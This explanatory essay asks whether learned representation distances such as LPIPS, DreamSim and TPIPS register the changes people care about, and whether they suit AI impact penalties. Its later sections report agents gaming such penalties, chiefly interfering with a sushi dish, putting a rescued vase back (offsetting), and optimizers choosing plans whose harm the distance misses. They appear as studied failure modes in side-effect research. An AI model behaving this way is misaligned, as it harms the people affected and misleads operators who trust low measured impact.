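# Can Learned Representation Distances Reliably Register the Changes Humans Care About?

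## What a representation distance is and what it would have to register

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as an image, a text or the state of a simulated world, into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) called its embedding. Training tends to give similar inputs nearby embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings, called a representation distance, can measure how different the inputs are. A representation distance designed to agree with human judgements of image similarity is usually called a perceptual metric.

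Engineers already use such distances to search image collections, filter datasets, remove duplicate documents and grade the output of image generators. The distances might also be useful in AI safety, where several proposals would penalize an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Each of these proposals needs a way to measure change, and a representation distance is a natural candidate if it registers the changes people care about.

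### From an input to a distance

CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, contains one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. It learns from images paired with captions, and training pulls the embedding of each image towards the embedding of its own caption. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, set out the standard way to read a distance off the image encoder. Write φ(x) for the embedding of an input x. The cosine similarity of two inputs is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

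$$\text{sim}(x_1, x_2) = \frac{\varphi(x_1)\cdot\varphi(x_2)}{\|\varphi(x_1)\|\,\|\varphi(x_2)\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they stand at right angles. The lengths of the vectors drop out. The distance is then

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \sqrt{1 - \text{sim}(x_1, x_2)}$$

which equals the straight-line distance between the two vectors, after scaling both to length one, divided by √2.

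The square root ensures that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route, as a proper distance requires. Suppose three vectors lie in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Without the root, each 45-degree step has length 0.29 and the two steps together come to 0.59, while the direct distance from the first vector to the last is 1. With the root, the steps add up to 1.08 and the rule holds. Mathematicians would still call d a pseudometric, because an encoder can give two different inputs the same vector, making the distance between them zero.

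Many researchers leave out the square root. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir et al., 2023), which introduced a perceptual metric of the same name, uses 1 − sim. Leaving out the root doesn't change which of two images is closer to a third, but it matters when the size of the distance matters, as it would in a penalty. A cosine similarity of 0.96 gives a distance of 0.04 without the root and 0.20 with it.

A distance need not come from the final embedding alone. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built one from the intermediate layers of an image-recognition network and named it Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS. Each layer of such a network produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at every position that records how strongly various learned features are present there. These features are the layer's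 channels. LPIPS runs both images through the network, scales the list at each position to length one, subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each channel by a weight, and squares and sums the result. It then averages over the positions in a layer and adds up the layers:

$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x_1, x_2) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{p=1}^{N_k} \sum_{c} \Big( w_{k,c} \, \big[ a_{k,p,c}(x_1) - a_{k,p,c}(x_2) \big] \Big)^2$$

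Here k runs over the K layers, p over the N positions in a layer's grid and c over the channels. The symbol a denotes the entries of an image's scaled lists, and w denotes the channel weights. With all weights equal to one, the formula reduces to a cosine distance at each position. In the simplest version, human judgements affect only the channel weights, and the rest of the network stays unchanged. For VGG, one of the networks in the study, there are 1,472 channel weights.

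Zhang and colleagues wanted to replace pixel-by-pixel comparison, which treats every pixel as independent of its neighbours. Blurring a photograph changes most pixel values only slightly, but people see a large difference. Their metric, LPIPS, handles this case better. However, because it averages over positions, a change confined to a small part of the image usually adds little to the total, even when that part is important to someone reading the image.

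### How researchers collect human judgements

Researchers need human judgments to test whether a distance agrees with people. People find it hard to give consistent numerical scores to pairs of images, so asking them for comparisons is more reliable, as Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*.

In a two-alternative forced choice test (2AFC), a participant sees a reference image and two variants and picks the variant closer to the reference. The metric picks the variant at the smaller distance, and its score is the share of cases in which the two choices match. Zhang and colleagues ran the test on image patches, 64 pixels square, that they had blurred, shifted, recoloured or otherwise distorted. Participants took about three seconds over each judgement. For the validation patches, the team collected five judgements per case and scored a metric by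 the share of people who agreed with it. If four out of five chose the left patch, a metric that also chose it scored 80%. A person who had an 80% chance of choosing the left patch would score only 68% on average (0.8² + 0.2²). A metric that always matches the majority can therefore outscore a typical individual, but no metric can reach 100% where people disagree.

Fu and colleagues handled disagreement differently, by dropping a triplet as soon as the votes on it split. They generated 100,000 triplets of whole images and showed them to participants in up to ten rounds. The 20,019 triplets that remained each had at least six unanimous votes. This produces clean data, but a high score on it covers only the kind of change people agree on.

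A weakness of 2AFC is that participants can choose which aspect of the images to attend to. Just-noticeable-difference (JND) tests leave less room for this because they ask whether two images are the same, a question with a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues showed a reference patch for one second and, after a quarter-second gap, a second patch for one second. Participants judged 27.9% of the test pairs to be identical. A good metric should assign the smallest distances to the pairs that people confuse. Across the methods in that study, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.928, which suggests that 2AFC answers reflect more than arbitrary choices about what to attend to. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) still uses both tests.

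In the odd-one-out task, participants see three objects, with no reference image, and click on the one that fits least well with the others. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* describes a version covering 1,854 objects, in which participants were told to focus on the object but not what should make one odd. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* computes a network's answer by taking the dot product of each pair of vectors (multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results). The pair with the largest dot product is treated as the similar one, and the remaining object is the network's odd one out. People often disagree on this task, which limits accuracy to 66.67%, according to *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler,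 Greff and colleagues, 2025). Guessing would give about 33%.

The tasks do not all measure the same thing. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to keep the subject of a picture from influencing the answers, so their data mostly concern low-level appearance. The odd-one-out task with whole objects draws on what people know. A dog and a fish look nothing alike, but next to a teapot they belong together because both are animals. The wording of the question matters too. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* reports a study in which people judged triplets of objects by appearance, by use and function, or by where they would expect to find them, depending on the instructions. Wang and colleagues collected about a million judgements in which participants compared images on a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. They argue that a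 single number for overall similarity is often ambiguous, since two images can match in shape and differ in colour. So "agrees with human judgement" always means agreement with the answers to a particular question, and none of the questions above was about which change would do more harm.

### Three things "change" can mean

Suppose a hospital room has a camera on the wall and a medication chart by the bed. During the afternoon, someone moves a chair from the window to the door, and someone changes one digit on the chart, so that a 10 mg dose becomes 70 mg.

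In the camera image, the chair is the much larger visible difference. It affects thousands of pixels and any visitor would notice it, while the digit affects only a handful. Difference in meaning concerns what an input states or depicts. The digit is the larger change in this sense, because the chart now gives another instruction while the room is still a room with a bed and a chair in it. Difference in consequences concerns what happens to people afterwards. The new dose may kill the patient, while the change to the chair will probably affect no one.

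Meaning and consequences go together in this example, but not always. If the patient went home last week, the altered digit means what it did before but has no effect. If the chair now blocks a fire door, it may matter a great deal. These consequences depend on facts that are not in the chart or the photograph, so even an encoder that captured meaning perfectly could not determine them from that input alone. From here on, a consequential change is one that matters to the people affected, whether or not it is easy to see.

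Text encoders can give similarly worded sentences similar embeddings even when their meanings differ in important ways. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, point out that a note recording a blood pressure of 120/80 and one recording 180/110 are almost the same sentence, although only the second describes a patient in danger. They tested 13 encoders on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, with two candidate answers that differed only in the number. The right answer's embedding was closer to the question's than the wrong answer's was 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Similarity can also stay high when changing one word reverses an instruction. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found a cosine similarity of 0.9608 between an instruction to withhold a study drug and one to administer it.

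Someone also has to specify which differences have serious consequences. *QureRadEmbed* (2026), a paper on embeddings for radiology reports, observes that the training objectives of general-purpose text encoders do not directly specify how much a wrong side, severity or measurement matters clinically. The same problem arises for physical states. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, note that every action rearranges particles, and that it hardly matters whether the US president's atoms sit slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. Looking only at large objects does not solve the problem. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss an AI whose actions have nudged the Earth slightly, but enough to shift the planets' orbits noticeably within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, that change would be far larger than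 the death of every human being.

### Misses, false alarms and the impact penalty

A representation distance can differ from human judgment in two ways. A miss is a change that matters to people but produces a small distance, as when the altered dose barely moves the embedding, and a false alarm is a change that does not matter but produces a large distance, as the moved chair might. Small and large are relative, so the distance for a harmful change has to be compared with the distances for the harmless changes that occur in ordinary work.

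These errors matter for agents because of side effects, the changes an agent causes that its task did not require. In reinforcement learning an agent receives a numerical reward and learns to collect as much of it as possible. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why designers find side effects hard to rule out: it is fairly easy to say what the task is, and very hard to list everything else the agent should leave alone. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a general discouragement of large changes can stand in, roughly, for the missing list. An impact penalty provides it:

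$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here s is the state of the world at time t, and R_spec is the reward the designer specified for the task. The baseline b is the state used for comparison, such as the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The distance d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and λ sets the penalty per unit of distance. Armstrong and Levinstein formulated the idea similarly, but added that the task reward should have an upper bound so that the agent cannot justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain.

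One of their suggestions was to describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, in the hope that no agent could gain great power without disturbing some of them. They did not have learned embeddings in mind for d, but an encoder could replace this hand-picked list with learned features, and d would then be the distance between the embeddings of the two states. This would save a great deal of work, but it would lose some of the protection that comes from tracking so many quantities, because an embedding contains far fewer numbers. The deployed system that Frias audited used 256 per text.

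Suppose, hypothetically, that moving the chair produces a distance of 0.30 and altering the dose produces a distance of 0.02. At λ = 10, the agent's penalty is 3 for moving the chair and 0.2 for altering the dose. Raising λ to 100 increases the dose penalty to 2, but it also increases the chair penalty to 30, and an agent deterred from moving a chair is of little use in a hospital. Changing λ scales both penalties equally, so the chair penalty stays 15 times the dose penalty.

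The example also shows why only a miss can hide a side effect. A false alarm penalizes the agent for something harmless and makes it too cautious, which the operators can see when the robot stands idle or takes absurd detours. With a miss, the harm happens but the agent receives almost no penalty, and the operators have no reason to look because the measured impact is low. False alarms can still cause harm indirectly. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a lot of harmless waste, and another produces a small amount that is mostly toxic. The large penalty on the harmless waste pushes the controller towards the toxic reaction, but the harm goes unregistered because the penalty on the toxic waste is small.

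Researchers differ over whether a learned distance could do better than mass does in that plant. Some think learned distances already follow human judgement well and will improve as developers train them on more of it. Recent evidence for this view includes work by Muttenthaler and colleagues. Others think the agreement holds on ordinary inputs but breaks down once someone or something searches for the distance's errors, as Croce and colleagues find when they attack standard perceptual metrics with tiny perturbations. A third group thinks distance between states is the wrong quantity, and that a penalty should instead depend on how an action changes what an agent can achieve afterwards, as in the attainable-utility approach that Naiff and Goel review.

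## The case that learned distances follow human judgement

People who expect learned distances to follow human judgement can point to a steady record since 2018. Encoders built for other purposes have matched human judgement better than formulas designed to measure similarity, and a modest amount of human data has improved them further. When researchers found a kind of similarity that existing metrics handled badly, they collected human judgements on it and trained a better metric.

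### From pixels to LPIPS

The older measures compare pixels directly. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) rescales the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which dates from 2004, compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. According to *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025), both belong to image compression, where the task is to check a compressed picture against its original. A slight change of viewpoint can distort their scores even when people see the same scene.

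Zhang and colleagues built the BAPPS dataset (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity) to see how much better a network could do. It contains about 484,000 2AFC judgements on small image patches. Some patches have one of 20 standard distortions or one of 308 combinations of them. Others have flaws that 96 small networks introduced when processing an image, and the rest come from real programs that sharpen, deblur, colour or interpolate pictures.

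Across the six test sets, people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Pixel distance agreed with them 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%, where guessing would give 50%. AlexNet, which was trained only to name the object in a photograph, reached 68.9%. Networks trained without labels came close to that. A network built by simple clustering reached 66.6%, compared with 64.3% for one with random weights. Zhang and colleagues concluded that agreement with people is a by-product of learning to predict important structure in the world.

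If that is right, better encoders should give better distances even if no one aims for this. Later evidence is mixed. Fu and colleagues point to two studies in which improving vision features eventually stopped increasing their agreement with people, so some human data seems necessary.

LPIPS uses such data to fit its channel weights. In each test case, the metric computes a distance to each of the two variants, and a small network converts these distances into the probability that a person picks the first variant. Training adjusts the weights to make the choices people made more probable. It also keeps every weight at or above zero, because a larger difference in some feature should never make two patches count as more alike. The best version with fitted weights scored 70.0%, which closes nearly two thirds of the gap between SSIM and human consistency.

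Zhang and colleagues also tried retraining every layer. On the artificial distortions, which resembled the training data, this raised AlexNet's score from 78.7% with fitted weights alone to 80.6%, close to the human score of 82.6%. On the output of real programs, its score fell from 65.3% to 64.3%. The drop is small, but it suggests that training on human judgements of one kind of change mostly improves a metric for that kind, and that general-purpose features transfer better to new kinds of change.

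### DreamSim and encoders realigned with people

A patch 64 pixels wide is too small to show whether a dog has turned round, while datasets of whole objects used comparisons as coarse as whether a kitchen is more like a giraffe or a beach. Fu and colleagues designed their triplet dataset, NIGHTS (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity), to test differences between these two scales. They made each triplet by giving an image generator the same short prompt three times, so the pictures share a subject but differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, layout or the number of items.

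To build DreamSim, they joined the embeddings of three encoders end to end: CLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and DINO, which learns from images without captions. They then tuned about 0.67% of each encoder's parameters to reduce the following loss:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; 0.05 - (d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{chosen}})\big)$$

Here d_chosen is the cosine distance from the reference to the variant people chose, and d_other is the distance to the variant they rejected. The loss is zero when the chosen variant is closer by at least 0.05, so training concentrates on the triplets the encoders still get wrong or only just get right.

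On NIGHTS triplets kept out of training, DreamSim agreed with people 96.16% of the time. Untuned DINO agreed about 90% of the time, and LPIPS 76.4% in a test by Wang and colleagues. NIGHTS includes only triplets on which people were unanimous, so it can't be used to measure how often people agree with each other, and the 96% is not comparable with the 70% that LPIPS reached on BAPPS. DreamSim and LPIPS score about the same on BAPPS.

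DreamSim also predicts human answers in experiments designed by others. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people judged whether a generated scene was the same as the original. Low DreamSim distances predicted the answer "same", but pixel similarity, measured by PSNR, did not.

Researchers have also used human judgements to fine-tune general-purpose encoders. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, then used it to fine-tune large vision encoders so that the embeddings reflected how people group things, from fine distinctions within a category to very broad ones. The realigned encoders matched human similarity judgements more closely and generalized better on ordinary vision tasks. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations* reports strong gains from tuning CLIP, DINO and other encoders on NIGHTS,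 but losses on some natural-image tasks that the encoders had previously done well on. Training for a different purpose can also help. Croce and colleagues trained CLIP encoders to resist tiny perturbations and found that these encoders agreed better with people.

### Agreement on separate dimensions, layers and objectives

A metric could score well on triplets by tracking one or two obvious properties. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) looked for a more detailed match. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. The team turned these ratings into an eight-dimensional map using multidimensional scaling, which places dissimilar items far apart. They then rotated and stretched the map to fit the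 one derived from people.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, positions on the map correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size. The correlation for red-green hue was only 0.32, but it rose to 0.80 when the team gave the map ten dimensions instead of eight. GPT-4o's ratings apparently contained information about hue, but hue had little effect on them, so a property can be present in a similarity space and still barely affect the distances.

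The map from GPT-4o also predicted how people sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories, and did so better than a map built from human similarity ratings. The human map was probably noisier, since most pairs had only one or two ratings. This result is encouraging for replacing expensive human comparisons. However, GPT-4o received both images at once, whereas an impact penalty would more likely compare embeddings computed separately. An embedding from one CLIP encoder in the same study gave a hue correlation of just 0.09.

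How well distances match human judgement also depends on the layer. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, measured cosine distances inside language models between the activations for different colours, musical pitches, tastes and emotions. Although these models learn only from text, the distances partly reproduced human arrangements such as the colour wheel. The match was weak in the early layers, strongest in the intermediate ones and mostly weaker again towards the end, though the arrangement of emotions persisted better. Singh and Chopra caution that similar geometry is not evidence of human-like perception.

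Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the training objective while holding the architecture and data fixed. The objectives ranged from only classifying images to only modelling which images are probable, with mixtures of the two in between. On all six benchmarks, a network trained on a mixture matched people most closely. The benchmarks included BAPPS and tests of how glossy a surface looks, how people's answers vary for an ambiguous picture, and whether shape or texture determines how an object is classified. Developers seldom choose a layer or an objective for its agreement with people, so these results suggest that learned distances could improve without larger models.

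### Pairs chosen to make models disagree

Networks that work quite differently often match human judgements about equally well on randomly chosen images, so it is hard to know whether any of them does so for the right reasons. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, give two explanations. First, flexible networks tend to make similar predictions about inputs that resemble their training data. Second, the properties of random faces vary together. Two faces that differ in shape usually also differ in colour and skin texture, so a distance that tracks only colour will often rank pairs of faces as people do.

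To distinguish between the models, they generated "controversial" pairs, using a search that adjusted the faces until the models' predictions conflicted. If two models rank the same pairs in opposite orders, they cannot both match a participant's ranking, so each judgement counts against at least one of them. Most judgements on random pairs fit all the models about equally well, so they give little evidence about which model is better.

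The six networks shared one architecture but were trained differently. One was trained to classify objects and another to recover the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind a rendered face. Two were trained to identify individuals and two to reconstruct images of faces, with one of each kind trained on photographs and the other on synthetic faces. The 864 participants saw six pairs of faces at a time and dragged them into order, from "same person" to the most dissimilar pair. Guo and colleagues then correlated each participant's ranking with the ranking by each network's distances.

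On random synthetic faces seen from the front, no two networks differed significantly. On controversial faces, two of the networks trained on synthetic images did clearly worse than the other four. When poses varied, the network that recovered shape and lighting differed from the weaker of the two reconstruction networks by 0.07 on random pairs and by 0.31 on controversial pairs, on a transformed correlation scale.

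Some of these results support the optimistic view. Within each type of face, the networks ranked in largely the same order, so random testing had understated the differences between them but not reversed them. The three best networks overall recovered shape and lighting, identified people in photographs, and classified objects, respectively. All three tasks benefit from discounting lighting and viewpoint.

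Other results count against it. No network matched human judgements as well as the participants' consistency would allow, and on frontal faces the shortfall was larger for controversial pairs. The best network and the best layer both depended on whether the faces were synthetic or photorealistic. Intermediate layers did best on frontal synthetic faces, and late layers did best on photorealistic ones. Someone designing a penalty has to choose a layer before knowing which situations the agent will meet.

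The method also cannot find errors that all six models share. If every network overlooked the same feature, nothing in the search would favour faces that differ in it.

### Similar in what respect?

Wang and colleagues built TPIPS (Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity), a metric that lets the user specify in words which aspect of the images to compare. LPIPS and DreamSim don't let the user choose the aspect.

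A language model first wrote three versions of a prompt that differed in five to seven properties, so that each picture would be the odd one out in some respects but not in others. In one example with three golden retrievers, only the first dog lies in tall grass while the other two sit on a short lawn, only the second is under an overcast sky, and only the third has autumn trees behind it. An image generator then produced the pictures, and a vision-language model checked the list of aspects against them. For each aspect, five people marked the picture that differed most or chose "can't tell". The dataset contains 24,342 triplets and 1,044,495 votes, with more than ten aspects per triplet on average.

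TPIPS is a fine-tuned vision-language model. Write s₂₃(c) for the similarity it assigns to images 2 and 3 with respect to aspect c. The more alike those two are, the more likely it is that people will pick image 1 as the odd one out:

$$p(1 \mid c) = \frac{e^{s_{23}(c)/\tau}}{e^{s_{23}(c)/\tau} + e^{s_{13}(c)/\tau} + e^{s_{12}(c)/\tau}}$$

The constant τ controls how sharply the probability responds to differences in similarity. Training raises the probability of the answers that people gave.

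Two people who judged the same aspect of the same triplet agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. As on BAPPS, this human figure is not an upper limit on a metric's score. LPIPS agreed with people 46.2% of the time and DreamSim 50.5%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the leading commercial models, scored 55.5% and 58.4% when they rated pairs of images for the named aspect. The best version of TPIPS reached 64.7%, which is 2.8 points below the human figure, while Gemini was 9.1 points below. Gemini improved to 62.0% when it received all three images at once, but still scored below TPIPS, which compares only two at a time.

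Wang and colleagues also tested TPIPS on the output of 17 image-processing programs not used in its training. It scored 79.3%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 73.7% and DreamSim at 72.9%, but ten points below the rate at which people agreed with each other.

One version of TPIPS embeds each image separately, together with the name of the aspect, and takes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. This makes it a representation distance like the others, and lowers its score on the odd-one-out test by only 0.6 points. The table shows the percentage agreement with people that Wang and colleagues measured for this version, LPIPS and DreamSim.

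| | BAPPS | NIGHTS | TPIPS triplets, overall similarity | TPIPS triplets, all aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| LPIPS | 68.4 | 76.4 | 53.9 | 46.2 |
| DreamSim | 68.3 | 96.2 | 65.1 | 50.5 |
| TPIPS | 67.3 | 94.0 | 66.5 | 64.1 |

TPIPS comes close to the older metrics on their own benchmarks without having trained on either. In the last two columns, DreamSim was almost as good as TPIPS when people judged which picture was most different overall, but it fell nearly 14 points behind across all the aspects, because it gives the same result whichever aspect people are judging. How similar two images are depends on the aspect being compared, so a metric that returns one number in effect fixes a mixture of aspects for the user.

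A short video in the study shows that overall similarity can hide how individual features change. The camera circles a teacup while sunlight comes and goes. Overall similarity to the first frame follows the camera angle and the light, but similarity in the number of cups hardly changes, and similarity in the position of the handle drops sharply as the handle moves from right to left.

The right mixture of layers also varies with the person and the task. In *CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026), 20 participants rewrote prompts to reproduce a target image, then ranked their own attempts by similarity to it. Refitting only the weights LPIPS uses to combine its layers made its distances match these rankings significantly better.

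The designer of an impact penalty could have TPIPS compare two views of the hospital room by the numbers on the medication chart, and the altered dose might then register strongly. But the designer would have to think of the chart beforehand, and a general penalty on change was supposed to make listing such aspects unnecessary. A language model could draw up the list, as one did for the dataset, although Wang and colleagues warn that such lists can systematically leave out aspects the model does not capture. TPIPS also has trouble isolating an aspect. When it compares pictures by the number of objects, it rates a picture of two ducks as closer to another picture of two ducks than to a picture of two other things.

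### What average agreement leaves untested

Suppose a 2AFC test used the hospital room as its reference image, with the moved chair in one variant and the altered dose in the other. Nearly everyone would pick the altered dose as the more similar picture, and the test would score a metric as correct for agreeing. The better a metric follows this kind of judgement, the more reliably it will assign the smaller distance to the dangerous change. The generated scenes that people called "same" raise a similar problem. DreamSim predicted their answers well, but a detail that people overlook at a glance may still matter to them later.

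Rare changes hardly affect an average score. The test portion of NIGHTS contains about 2,000 triplets. If four of them depended on a changed label or a missing safety catch, a metric that got all four wrong would lose 0.2 percentage points, less than the standard error of 0.5 points that Wang and colleagues report for DreamSim on that benchmark. Such cases are probably even rarer, because researchers build these datasets in ways that tend to exclude them. The unanimity rule keeps doubtful cases out of NIGHTS, and Wang and colleagues instructed their language model to make the pictures distinguishable at a glance. DreamSim also gives more weight to foreground objects than to the background, where a wall chart would usually be.

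The benchmarks also sample cases independently of the metric's errors, but an optimizer's choices depend on those errors. Suppose one plan in a thousand does serious harm that the distance misses. A random sample of fifty plans will probably not include such a plan. An agent that compares many thousands of plans and prefers those with small measured changes is much more likely to select one, because the missed harm makes its measured change too small. Trinh and colleagues raise a mild form of this concern, that people who use a similarity score to guide their prompts may make changes that improve the score but make the picture less like the target.

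## Distance between states or loss of options: what an impact penalty should measure

Even if a representation distance perfectly matched human judgments of which states are alike, it might still be the wrong thing for an impact penalty to measure. Some researchers have tried penalizing distance from a baseline state. Others, most prominently the AI researcher Alexander Turner, think that impact is a change in what someone can still achieve, and that state distance corresponds to it only by coincidence.

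### The case for penalizing distance

The appeal of distance is that nobody has to list the bad changes in advance. To measure it, Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI is switched on (event X) with the world in which it never is (¬X). To make the second world a real possibility, they imagine that the start signal passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. One of their measures describes each possible world w by a vector V, which holds the values of the billions of chosen variables, and takes the largest difference in probability:

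$$R = \max_{w} \big| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \big|$$

Comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes keeps chance events from counting as impact. Suppose the AI serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and the apricots lead the voter to switch candidates. The outcome changes a great deal, but nobody could have predicted that from the breakfast, so the probabilities barely change.

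The proposal is meant to detect early that an AI is gaining power, before it can set every variable to any value. But someone has to choose the variables, and Lindner and colleagues note that the proposal depends on a semantically meaningful representation of the state.

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, developed a state-distance penalty that works with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Naiff and Goel write it out in terms of features. At each step the agent pays for the growth in its distance from the baseline, not for the distance itself:

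$$p_t = \gamma\, d\big(\varphi(s_{t+1}), \varphi(b_{t+1})\big) - d\big(\varphi(s_t), \varphi(b_t)\big)$$

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Write d_t for the distance at time t. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted penalties add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t p_t = \gamma^T d_T - d_0$$

because the distance at each intermediate step appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent begins at the baseline, so d_0 is zero, and the total depends only on the final state. An agent can open a door on its way out and close it again at no net cost, whereas a penalty on the distance itself would charge for every step the door stood open. In simulated grid worlds, the penalty prevented side effects while letting agents finish their tasks.

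The same cancellation also removes the penalty for harm that leaves no trace at the end. If a robot knocks a patient over and a nurse gets the patient back into bed, the final state may look much like the baseline. Because the total depends on one comparison, a large distance earlier in the episode can't make up for a change that the distance misses in the final state. Griffin and colleagues studied what happens when a designer picks the wrong penalty, and derived the conditions under which the agent's best behaviour stays the same and bounds on the error when it doesn't.

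### Which state to compare with

Many of the problems with impact penalties come from the choice of baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests three baselines in small grid worlds that are each designed to expose a particular kind of bad behaviour.

The starting state is the simplest baseline and requires no prediction, but using it penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With no penalty, the agent usually left the dish alone. With two of the three measures that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline, it learned to take the dish away, because the person eating the meal would be an irreversible departure from the starting state.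 Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But a penalty measured from this baseline can punish the agent for achieving the result its task was meant to achieve. In another test, the agent receives a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting. Arbital's *Low impact*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths at its old level. Griffin and colleagues'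 penalty doesn't prevent offsetting if it uses this baseline, since an agent that restores the baseline before the end receives no overall penalty.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Delayed effects are harder to handle. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also has it on the belt, so the breakage isn't penalized. The usual remedy is to simulate what would follow the action and what would follow skipping it, with the agent idle in both cases, and compare the results. But Lindner and colleagues point out that this simulation treats a jump as if the agent could do nothing to prepare for landing.

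Krakovna and colleagues also argue that some offsetting is desirable. Suppose an agent opens the door to go shopping, and wind through the open door would knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then prevents the break by closing the door. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. They imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where letting go of the controls at any moment means a crash. Compared with that crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty.

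Chaotic systems cause problems for all three baselines. Any movement eventually rearranges the weather, so every action may seem to have an enormous impact. Arbital's page suggests that the agent might as well put the air where it is useful, or build a weather-control system so that its later actions disturb nothing. Reducing the penalty's weight would let the agent act, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no safe weight. An operator who lowers it step by step could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does serious harm.

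### The objection that state is the wrong quantity

Arbital's page also raises a problem that no choice of baseline would solve. If a designer describes the world by a set of variables and asks the agent to disturb as few of them as possible, deciding which variables matter is itself a complicated question of values. For example, if an agent paints all cars pink, people will notice that their cars are pink, which is acceptable. If the paint contains self-replicating nanomachines, they may keep spreading after the job is done, which is bad. Both are further effects of the completed task. If the designer can distinguish them only by calling one acceptable and the other bad, the designer needs the values that a general measure of impact was supposed to make unnecessary.

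The page still expresses hope that "have fewer side effects" will be simpler to teach than a full list of bad effects. As a fallback, it suggests using the measure to rank a plan's effects so that human operators can review the large ones, but any effects the measure missed would undermine this use too.

Turner goes further in the 2019 essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would greatly change the state of the universe, but it would not matter to anyone. Losing your keys, failing an important exam or losing your sight changes far less physically and matters much more. Turner also argues that a $20,000 bonus would feel just as important if you had no idea what anything is made of. On this view, an event has an impact on someone when it changes how well they can get what they want, which Turner calls their attainable utility. This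 requires some physical change, but most physical changes have no such effect.

A software agent can lose an option just by reading something. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests language-model agents in settings where reading an item can rule out a change the agent needs to make later. Recent evaluations of side effects test for actions that alter the state, and count an unnecessary read as a wasted step at most.

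These examples count more against distances between particles or objects than against learned distances. A commenter on Turner's essay argued that any useful agent has an internal representation that gives little weight to displaced air and a lot of weight to people, if people affect its goals. The results on images lend this some support, since distances in networks trained only to name objects partly match human judgments of similarity. But a representation can be useful for the agent's task without containing what matters to others. For example, a cleaning robot needs to represent where the chair is, but not the dose on the medication chart.

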